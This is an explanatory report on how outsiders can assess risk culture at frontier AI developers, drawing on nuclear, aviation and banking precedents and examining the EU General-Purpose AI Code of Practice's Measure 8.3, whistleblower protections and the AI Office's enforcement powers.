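# External assessment of risk culture at frontier AI developers: the provisions and proposals

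## Risk culture and what an outside assessment of it involves

Risk culture is the set of shared habits, incentives and attitudes that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. The term comes from banking. The nuclear power industry has an older term, safety culture, for much the same thing. Both now appear in debates about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rules for these companies mostly concern what the models can do, how the developer tests them and what safeguards surround them. Some laws, codes and proposals also cover the organisation, and Measure 8.3 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does so under the name of risk culture. In an external assessment, a regulator, auditor, research group or other outsider judges the developer's risk culture.

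### Two terms with different priorities

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread quickly without an agreed meaning, so the same advisory group wrote the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) to define it. In short, safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The 1991 definition covers only nuclear plants, but an IAEA web page, also titled *Safety Culture*, widens it to "protection and safety issues" in general.

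Bank supervisors use a different definition of risk culture. The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), a consultation draft from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, borrows its definition from a banking trade association: the norms of behaviour that determine how well people can together identify risks, discuss them openly and act on them. The definition does not put safety first. A bank earns money by taking risks, and its supervisors ask whether it stays within the limits its board has agreed. On its page for the final guidance, the Financial Stability Board (2014) adds that it sets no "target" culture. An AI developer could discuss a severe risk frankly, knowingly accept it and satisfy the banking definition while failing the nuclear one.

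Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it develops fast and unpredictably, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where the two fields differ. Safety culture is one such concept. Its definition applies easily to AI companies, but several of the measures that nuclear plants use alongside it, such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation exposure, have no obvious counterpart there.

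### Structure, policy and practice

An organisation's governance structure consists of its committees, job titles and reporting lines. An AI developer's written policies include its safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Culture concerns what staff do with the structure and the policies when a deadline is close. The Financial Stability Board's draft treats governance and pay rules as foundations that contribute to a sound risk culture but do not determine it. The IAEA's advisers similarly thought procedures inadequate if staff carry them out mechanically. They also expected every organisation to say it was already doing all this.

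Structure and policy are easier to check than culture. Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014) reports that supervisors, who had interviewed banks for years with this problem in mind, considered the "hardware" of controls and processes much easier to assess than the "software" behind it.

Boeing's internal reporting channel shows how much practice can differ from policy. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the company's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and brought all engineers under the chief engineer. In 2019 Boeing also launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about safety and other concerns. Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, selected an expert panel to conduct it. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation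 Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* contains the panel's findings from February 2024.

Boeing's written procedures were fairly good. Its safety management procedures reflected the international and American frameworks, and its governing document named Speak Up as a preferred way to report. But staff told the panel that they doubted the portal kept them anonymous, did not know which of several systems to use, and preferred to go to their manager instead of using any of them. Those who did file a report did not always hear what came of it. Managers might also have to investigate reports from the same reporting line in which they decided pay and promotion.

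An assessor would have learned little here from the number of reports, because staff may file few reports either when they have few concerns or when they do not trust the reporting channel. Telling a manager instead is not bad in itself, but a concern raised that way may leave no record, and the manager may decide whether it goes any further.

There are signs of the same gap at AI companies, though the evidence is thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, rates AI companies only on how open they are about their whistleblowing policies, not on whether their systems work. Its campaign text, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal channels, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. The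 interviews come from an advocacy campaign, however, and "many" does not give a proportion. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports a study in which workers kept quiet for fear of damage to their reputations, but "AI workers" may be a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers.

### Why culture might matter for AI risk

The main argument for a regulator to assess risk culture, rather than only test the models, is that organisations have had disasters while following their own safety procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the process she called normalisation of deviance, people tolerate a departure from the rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal.

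For years before the accident, engineers had seen and recorded erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might cause the seals to fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. They lost the argument, and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe, and nobody knowingly put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives.

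Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this account to frontier developers. They take four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure:

- Production pressure makes caution expensive and shifts the burden of proof to whoever argues for it.
- False assurance from prior success turns the absence of disaster into evidence of safety.
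- Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, arises when the division of labour and the chain of command keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.

*Challenger* illustrates the pressure and the false assurance. The paper's example of structural secrecy is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators there had grown used to working around small faults without reporting them. The example of weak oversight is the 737 MAX. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work, and FAA managers overruled objections from their own engineers.

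Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI developers at once. A handful of companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China. When a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are sound. Safety teams may document a problem but lack the authority to change a launch decision. The developers also write, run and enforce the safety frameworks that are supposed to restrain them. If this is right, an assessor who checks only that each safety process took place will miss the drift, because it happens inside those processes.

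The evidence for drift is weaker than the historical cases make it look. Barkett and colleagues chose organisations that had failed, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and developers have rewritten their frameworks, which is consistent with both drift and learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest that revisions following new safety findings point to learning and those following a competitor's move point to drift, but they leave that test to future work. They also grant that AI developers know far more about such dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although knowing about a risk did not help the engineers who warned about the O-rings.

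David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped to draft its safety framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic* (summarised in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*), he wrote that frontier developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and that the debate had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. To weigh one former employee's judgement against a company statement, an assessor would want to know who asked for each pause, how long the decision took and who opposed it.

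### What an outsider can collect

Nobody can inspect an attitude directly, so in 1991 the IAEA's advisers proposed looking for visible signs of it, or indicators. The Financial Stability Board's draft sorts its indicators into four groups: tone from the top (what leaders say and do that tells staff how much risk matters), accountability, effective challenge and incentives. It warns supervisors against interpreting any one of them alone. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* covers surveys, interviews, document review and observation as assessment methods. Examining records of past decisions deserves to be treated as a separate method.

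**Documents** show what an organisation has promised and whom it has made responsible. They can also reveal incentives. The FAA panel worked out from Boeing's proxy statement to shareholders that product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. But a written policy doesn't show whether anyone acts on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their published texts, and gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 75% for speak-up culture because its framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. xAI received 50% for risk culture, largely because the framework mentions a survey of employees. That survey asks staff to forecast AI progress, which has little to do with how their managers respond to bad news.

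**Interviews** show how staff understand the rules and where senior management's account differs from that of the staff below them. The Boeing panel found such a disconnect after more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with people at Boeing from the production line to the board. Interviewees may be guarded, and some at Boeing said the company's legal department had briefed them beforehand.

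**Anonymous surveys** show how widely staff share an attitude and how much it varies between teams. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* used a questionnaire to compare 113 business units in three large banks. A stronger risk culture was generally associated with more speaking up and less manipulation of controls. This is some evidence that such surveys measure something real, although the correlation does not show which came first. AIWI and Coventry University have opened a survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and what happens after staff raise concerns. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI says that it will not compare companies. Those choices protect staff, but they also mean that the survey cannot be used to judge any single developer.

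**Observation** shows what people do in their ordinary work, for instance whether a junior engineer interrupts a launch meeting and what happens next. An IAEA leaflet cautions that behaviour is only the visible part of a culture, and that assessors have to infer people's shared assumptions from it. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for conflicts between what people do and the values their organisation professes. Observers have to be on site, and people may behave better while being watched.

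**Records of past decisions** show whether an organisation put safety or schedule first when the two conflicted. The IAEA's advisers listed how thoroughly incidents are reviewed, and how strongly the organisation responds to the reviews, among the important indicators. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests tracking how quickly managers deal with problems that auditors and supervisors raise. Someone who does not share the organisation's sense of what is normal still has to read these records, since NASA's own files had documented the O-ring erosion for years. Outsiders without access depend on leaks. AIWI identified sixteen cases in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, and lists examples from March 2025 to February 2026. Although a leak is good evidence that someone was worried, it is poor evidence of how the company handled the concern.

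### Four questions for any assessment

Assessments of culture differ in who conducts them, what standard and evidence they use, and what consequences follow. All four are clear in the Boeing review. The assessors were outside experts working under an act of Congress, though they signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing that kept proprietary material out of their report. The act named the standard, a safety manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the panel held that Boeing had to demonstrate its commitment. The panel drew on interviews, seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents. It could only make recommendations. It made 53, and Boeing had six months to draw up an action plan. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53, seven of which concerned the FAA alone, and undertook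 to track each to completion.

For AI developers, the answers vary much more. The assessor may be a public official, an auditor paid by the developer or a nonprofit that works from published documents. The standard may mention culture explicitly, or it may require only internal controls, reporting channels or audits and leave the assessor to infer the culture from those. Even a standard that mentions culture can be hard to fail. Where supervisors have no target culture in mind, as in the Financial Stability Board's guidance, they look at whether a firm can define its own risk culture, document it and find the gaps, which is easier for a firm with good paperwork.

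The consequences of a poor assessment range from a low score on a public list to the loss of permission to develop a model, and they also affect the evidence. If a bad survey result could stop a training run, managers have a reason to coach staff on their answers, and staff have a reason to soften them. The IAEA's advisers saw a similar problem inside nuclear plants. They wanted managers to discipline gross negligence, but not in a way that encouraged staff to hide their errors.

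## What the EU Code of Practice asks of a developer's risk culture

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, is a voluntary way for those companies to show that they meet the duties. It covers culture in Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. Signatories commit to defining who is responsible (Measure 8.1), giving those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promoting a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3).

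The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the "default and straightforward means" of doing so. According to the Code's statement of objectives, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

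### Responsibilities and resources

Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Signatories must allocate these across the organisation, from the board and executives to operational teams, and to internal and outside auditors where they have them. The measure also describes one arrangement in detail, and a developer that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

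| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Simplified version for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk processes | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Mainly one member of the board |
| Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research | None |
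| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance to the board that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function and outside assurance as appropriate | The board reviews the processes itself from time to time |

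The executive who monitors the risks therefore cannot be the one seeking approval for a product. An outsider can check most of this from an organisation chart, job descriptions and board papers, but these documents do not show whether the chief risk officer's objections ever change a decision.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the staff, money, access to information and computing power that go to the people with these responsibilities. Even a fully staffed safety team can't test a large model without the chips to run it. The measure sets no budget or ratio and requires only that resources be "appropriate" for the systemic risks. An assessor could compare what the safety teams requested over a year with what they received, and ask who turned down the rest.

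### From encouragement to commitment

Risk culture became a commitment in stages. The Commission published the first draft of the Code in November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that December, encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture but did not commit them to it. Its one sentence on the subject covered the tone set by leadership, open challenge and incentives, including rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally. A note on the changes listed a healthy risk culture among the stakeholder suggestions that the drafters had addressed with new performance indicators and voluntary measures.

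That draft attached key performance indicators (KPIs), or tests of compliance, to most of its commitments. The three KPIs for the commitment that mentioned culture did not measure culture, but covered the appointment of a chief risk officer, oversight by the board, and a periodic assessment of whether responsibilities and resources were adequate.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave culture its own measure, which used the verb "shall" and listed five signs of a healthy culture. The drafters reported that some stakeholders had found the earlier commitment too prescriptive, partly because they had read the KPIs as compulsory. Stakeholders had also asked which existing standards would count as compliance. In response, the drafters removed the KPIs, stated the commitment's goal and described some ways to meet it, while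 leaving room for others. They did not explain why they made culture a commitment in a revision meant to make the text less prescriptive.

The final text of July 2025 kept the commitment and expanded the list to seven indicators. The two new ones, on informing staff about whistleblower protection and on retaliation, cover a subject that had its own commitment in the earlier drafts. Commitment 8 no longer has a note explaining the changes, so readers have to infer the reasons for the last revisions from the wording.

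Outside commentary has mostly treated the chapter as a set of rules about models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to "test and secure their models". That description fits most of the chapter, as the culture measure takes up less than a page.

### What Measure 8.3 requires

Under the final version of Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and will take appropriate measures to ensure that people with assigned responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

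A developer can promote a healthy culture without achieving one, but the indicators mix the company's actions, such as informing workers of their protection each year, with results, such as a survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. A developer that tried hard and got a poor survey result could argue that it had still promoted a healthy culture. An assessor could reply that survey results count as evidence under the measure itself.

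The duty to ensure a reasoned and balanced approach is stronger than the general duty to promote a healthy culture, but it covers fewer people. It applies to those who hold one of the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1, who may include operational managers and outside auditors as well as the board. It does not cover a researcher with no assigned role in risk management, even one who notices something alarming during training. Only the general duty covers that person.

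The final text of Measure 8.3 does not define "reasoned" or "balanced". The third draft used the phrase "measured and balanced" and explained that the people responsible should not be inappropriately risk-seeking, ignorant of risk or risk-averse, given the level of risk from the developer's models. "Reasoned" suggests that an assessor could expect to find written reasons for a decision, whichever way it went. "Balanced" still implies that people can be too cautious.

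That idea puts the Code closer to the bank supervisors' risk culture than to the nuclear industry's safety culture, because a company could knowingly accept a severe risk and describe its approach as balanced. Other parts of the chapter limit this freedom. Signatories must set criteria in advance for which systemic risks are acceptable, and apply them before a model goes on the market. The recitals, which guide interpretation, require every measure to be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. They also give the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data are incomplete.

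### The indicators and the records behind them

The Code lists the indicators of a healthy risk culture but rarely specifies which documents would prove that a developer meets them, so an assessor has to work that out.

The Code first lists setting the tone from the top, for example by leaders clearly communicating the safety framework to staff. Dated messages from the chief executive, recordings of company meetings and training material for new employees would all show this, but they are easy to produce. Messages the same leaders wrote when the framework was about to delay a launch would be more informative.

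The next indicator is "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". The relevant records are minutes of launch meetings, written objections, the replies to them and any resulting change in the decision. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation and to provide this information to the AI Office on request, but it does not expressly require them to record who disagreed. Records that show only unanimous decisions may therefore mean that everyone agreed or that nobody wrote down the objections.

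Under one indicator, staff who assess systemic risk should have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence to give an unbiased assessment. Bonus criteria, promotion decisions and reporting lines would show part of this. An assessor would also want to know whether the executive waiting for a safety evaluation sets the evaluators' pay. Successive versions of an evaluation report, with the names of the people who edited it, would show whether anyone softened the findings. The final text added independence and dropped the rewards for caution and for flagging risks, which both earlier drafts gave as examples.

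Anonymous surveys should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the developer's safety framework. An assessor cannot judge this from the headline percentages alone and also needs the questions, the response rate, the results for each team and the name of whoever ran the survey.

The fifth indicator is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports appropriately. The natural record is a case log with the date and subject of each report, the time to a first response and the outcome. The second draft included nearly the same record among the KPIs of its whistleblowing commitment, but the final text has no equivalent. Use and follow-up should be assessed together, because the number of reports means little by itself, as the Boeing case showed. The Code doesn't specify how many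 reports amount to active use, and the right number could differ between companies.

The sixth indicator is the easiest to check. Signatories inform workers every year of their whistleblower protection policy and make it readily available, for instance on their website. A dated email and a web page are enough to show compliance, and anyone can view the web page. But a yearly email does little to reduce the distrust of internal channels that AIWI found in its interviews.

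### Whom the wording on retaliation protects

The last indicator concerns retaliation "in any form" against people who disclose information about systemic risks. Its examples are dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it covers both direct and indirect harm. The wording is broad enough to include the subtle penalties that one of AIWI's interviewees expected.

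The final text also broadens who is protected, from "any worker" in the third draft to "any person" with information from work-related activities performed for the signatory. This plausibly includes contractors, former employees and outside testers. The person needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, so someone who makes an honest mistake should still be protected.

The text is less clear about who may receive the information. It refers to a person "publishing or providing information" and, after a long interruption, "to competent authorities". An engineer who goes to a newspaper is protected if "to competent authorities" applies only to "providing", but not if it also applies to "publishing". The first, wider reading seems better. People do not normally publish to an authority, so the narrower reading makes "publishing" almost redundant. The third draft covered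 only disclosure to the authorities, which suggests that the drafters added "publishing" on purpose. But the grammar allows both readings, and few employees would want to risk their job by relying on the wider one.

Neither reading covers someone who raises a concern only inside the company. If a researcher tells her manager that a safety test was inadequate and then loses her place on the project, the final indicator does not apply. The indicators about open challenge and reporting channels are relevant, but neither mentions retaliation. This is a serious gap because a concern usually reaches a manager well before it reaches a regulator.

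EU law fills part of this gap. A recital preserves all obligations under Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law. The second draft summarised the directive as requiring confidential internal channels, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, and as forbidding all forms of retaliation. The drafters first restated these duties as a commitment in the Code. Stakeholders objected that a summary might diverge from the directive and create legal ambiguity, so the third draft moved the reference to a proposed recital. Stakeholders also pointed out that the directive does not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the drafters added a separate commitment for signatories of any size, with what they called a "modest" requirement not to retaliate.

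In the final text, that requirement remains only as an example of an indicator. The drafters widened the protection but weakened it. Staff whom the directive covers lose little, but workers at very small signatories or outside the EU may have to rely on the indicator or on whatever protection national law offers.

Retaliation is also the hardest of the seven to document, because the developer has to show that it did not happen. An assessor could compare employees' pay, ratings and assignments before and after they reported concerns, and look for lawsuits or restrictive exit agreements. But if someone went to the authorities in confidence, the developer should not know who they are and so cannot compile this evidence. Only the authority that received the report, or an outsider whom the whistleblower trusts, could make the comparison.

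### The legal weight of an example

Measure 8.3 introduces its list with the words "Examples of indicators" and joins the last two items with "and/or". A signatory therefore does not break the Code merely by never running a survey. It can point to some of the indicators or to other evidence of a healthy culture, but even showing all seven does not guarantee that it has done enough.

Under Measure 8.1, a developer that adopts the arrangement in the table is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, and an assessor who disagrees has to explain what is wrong. The culture measure has no such presumption and no threshold. In the third draft, by contrast, a signatory counted as having fulfilled the culture measure if it followed either certain clauses of two risk management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Govern 4, a part of the AI Risk Management Framework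 from NIST, the American standards agency.

Its removal makes the measure harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, since a company can follow a management standard while its staff stay silent. It also makes the measure less predictable. According to a recital, signatories may still be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the same ground. A standard is therefore useful evidence, but it does not have the automatic effect it would have had under the draft.

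Smaller firms get no simplified version of Measure 8.3, although a recital states the general principle that they should have simpler ways to comply. This may matter little in practice, because none of the indicators is compulsory. A firm of 40 people could reasonably skip the survey and rely on records of how it handled disagreements, since answers from a safety team of three would hardly be anonymous.

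The flexibility is defensible because companies differ and a fixed list of tests would encourage them to produce documents that satisfy the tests. The drafters had also heard complaints that their earlier text was too prescriptive. But the flexible wording makes a breach hard to prove. The AI Office would have to argue from the evidence as a whole that a developer had failed to promote a healthy culture, while the developer could point to a stronger indicator for each weak one.

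A developer's own safety framework may be more specific than the Code. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to describe in the framework how they allocate responsibility under Commitment 8. It also requires a high-level description of the processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a sample framework with a separate section on promoting a healthy risk culture.

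Signatories have to implement the measures in their framework and assess the framework at least every 12 months, including any instances in which they did not follow it and why. If a company commits in its framework to a yearly survey by an outside firm with results for each team, it has to record and explain any missed survey. A cautious legal department would therefore commit the company only to fostering openness, because that leaves nothing definite to depart from.

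### An invented survey

Suppose a developer with 600 staff runs an anonymous survey and gets 270 replies, a response rate of 45%. Of these, 216 say they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk, so the company reports a result of 80%.

The share among all staff could be very different. If none of the 330 people who did not reply is comfortable, the share is 216 out of 600, or 36%. If all of them are, it is 546 out of 600, or 91%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the people who did not reply may well differ from those who did, because anyone who doubts that the survey is anonymous has a reason to ignore it. With 540 replies and the same 80%, the range would be 72% to 82%.

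An average can also hide a poor result in the team that matters most. For example, 50 of the 270 replies might come from the people who test models for dangerous capabilities. If only 20 of those 50 are comfortable, but 196 of the other 220 are, the result for the company is still 80%.

Measure 8.3 does not specify whether 80% is enough, how many staff must reply or whether the company must break the results down by team. It has no standard questions, so a developer can ask whether staff feel comfortable talking to their manager without asking whether they would object in a launch meeting. It also does not specify who should run the survey. This could be the developer's personnel department, a consultancy the developer pays or a university it does not pay, and staff might well answer each differently.

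## Who checks risk culture under the EU AI Act

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees providers of general-purpose AI models, judges whether a signatory has done enough under Measure 8.3. The developer with the 80% survey result would not have to send that result to the Office. The Code does not require a separate report on risk culture, so the Office has to rely on documents that developers write for other purposes, further information it asks for, or what someone inside the company tells it.

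### The documents a developer sends or keeps

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What it must report about culture |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | Within five business days of its final approval in the company | Who holds each responsibility, and arguably an outline of culture measures |
| The developer's assessment of its own framework (Measure 1.3) | Only on request | Any failure to follow the framework, including what it promises on culture |
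| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | Nothing directly |
| Serious incident report (Commitment 9) | First report within 2 to 15 days, with the causes later | Nothing directly |
| Other records (Measure 10.1) | Only on request | Processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk |

There is a good argument that the framework has to cover risk culture, although Measure 1.1 does not mention it. The framework must outline the developer's measures for mitigating systemic risk, and the glossary that Samwald and colleagues attached to the Code counts measures under Commitment 8, which include promoting a healthy risk culture, as "governance mitigations". Even then, a single vague sentence about risk culture might meet the requirement.

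The yearly framework assessment could reveal more. A developer must do it early if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from its models are no longer acceptable. It must judge whether its processes suit the risks it expects over the next 12 months, and plan remedies where it might fail to follow the framework again. But the developer assesses itself, and Measure 1.4 requires it to send the Office only the framework and its updates. If the assessment leads to an update, the developer includes a changelog with the reasons, but if it concludes that no change is needed, it sends nothing unless the Office asks.

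In a Model Report, the developer explains why it considers the risks from a model acceptable. It is required to describe its safety and security mitigations, but not its governance mitigations. Two other required items are relevant to risk culture: how the developer decided to proceed, and what access and other resources it gave the people who tested the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If successive reports showed that testers had only eight days before a launch, the Office would have evidence of production pressure without asking anyone about their attitudes. Outside evaluators can also send the Office their own account of the resources they received, which makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate them.

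Incident reports may come closest to covering risk culture, because they must eventually include a root cause analysis. That analysis covers any failure of the measures against systemic risk, which under the glossary's definition include governance measures, so it would cover an engineer's warning that was ignored. However, the provision focuses on the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, so a company could plausibly analyse only the technical cause.

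Measure 10.1 covers most of what remains. It requires developers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but sets no such period for records of processes and key decisions. Developers may also wait to compile those records until the Office asks for them. A file that a legal department assembles after a request is weaker evidence than minutes taken when the decision was made, particularly about who objected.

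### Where the Code requires outsiders

The Code's firmest requirements for outside assessment concern model testing. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the developer's own staff, to test a model for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

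Appendix 4.5, on security, requires outside reviews where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate" for the systemic risks. It also has developers carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", but to guard against insider threats such as theft or sabotage. A reviewer could rate these controls excellent even if the company's staff were afraid to question a launch.

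Under Measure 8.1, developers need external assurance of their risk management as a whole, which includes risk culture, only "as appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that a developer with very capable models and a weak internal audit team needs an outside check. But the developer makes that judgement first, and the Code gives no test for when internal assurance is no longer enough.

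The outside assurer also faces looser conditions than a model evaluator. The Code defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and uses that term for evaluators and security reviewers. Measure 8.1 refers only to "external" assurance and gives third-party auditors as an example. The assurer reports to the board or a similar body. Signatories must attach available reports from model evaluators and security reviewers to the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, but need not attach one on governance. The AI Office might therefore never learn of an auditor's report to the board that staff fear speaking up.

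Outside evaluators may notice some of this anyway, because they see whether a developer gives them enough time and how it reacts to unwelcome results. Measure 3.5 forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who test models already on the market, provided they follow certain rules, and generally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days. However, evaluators learn little about the company beyond the teams they deal with.

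### What the AI Office may demand

The Office's main way to get the missing records is Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents and any other information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

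This power should cover most of the written records behind the seven indicators, from survey results to launch minutes. It also gives developers a reason to be careful with summary figures. For example, a company would risk giving a misleading answer if it told the Office that 80% of its staff were comfortable raising concerns when only 45% had replied to the survey.

If the information is insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the European Commission request access to the source code, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at every level available to the developer's own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are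 doing. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

All this access is to the model. The regulation has no provision for interviewing staff, running a survey or entering a developer's premises. It sets out how the Commission uses its powers under the Act, and its recitals describe the Article 92 powers as evaluating models, appointing experts and requesting access. This suggests that the Office can demand staff survey results and written explanations from a company, but cannot conduct a survey itself or summon an engineer. It could presumably invite staff to talk voluntarily. The panel that reviewed Boeing, by contrast, relied heavily on interviews.

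Recent amendments complicate the question of whether the Office can enter a developer's premises. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among the new powers that the Office gained on 27 July 2026. The amending law's recitals, available on EUR-Lex, connect those inspections with AI systems, meaning products built on a model. The Office supervises many such systems where the same company or group makes both the product and the model. Inspectors might therefore enter a frontier developer's offices to check its chatbot. However, the Code's safety chapter covers models, not systems. The recitals leave open whether the Office could use what inspectors learned about the company's culture in a case about the model. They do state that the Office may not use one power to get around the limits on a related one.

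### What could follow from a bad finding

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

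The Code is voluntary, so to fine a developer the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act itself, and poor survey results alone would not be enough. Evidence of a bad risk culture would probably be most useful in supporting a wider case, for instance that a developer had assessed its risks inadequately because nobody could challenge the head of research.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start only when the conduct stops, which would help the Commission in a case about habits built up over years.

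In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It may do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds that, at first sight, the developer has infringed the Act. A weak risk culture alone would be unlikely to meet that test.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. It is less clear what a corrective order about culture would require. The Office could tell a developer to open a reporting channel or repeat a survey, but it can't make staff trust the channel.

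### Staff who contact the Office themselves

The Office seems unable to summon employees, but they can contact it. Help Net Security describes an anonymous online whistleblower tool for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a model provider. The Office can use a secure inbox to ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. This is the closest substitute for interviewing employees about culture. The Office's ordinary complaints tool is unsuitable because it excludes the duties of model providers and requires complainants to identify themselves.

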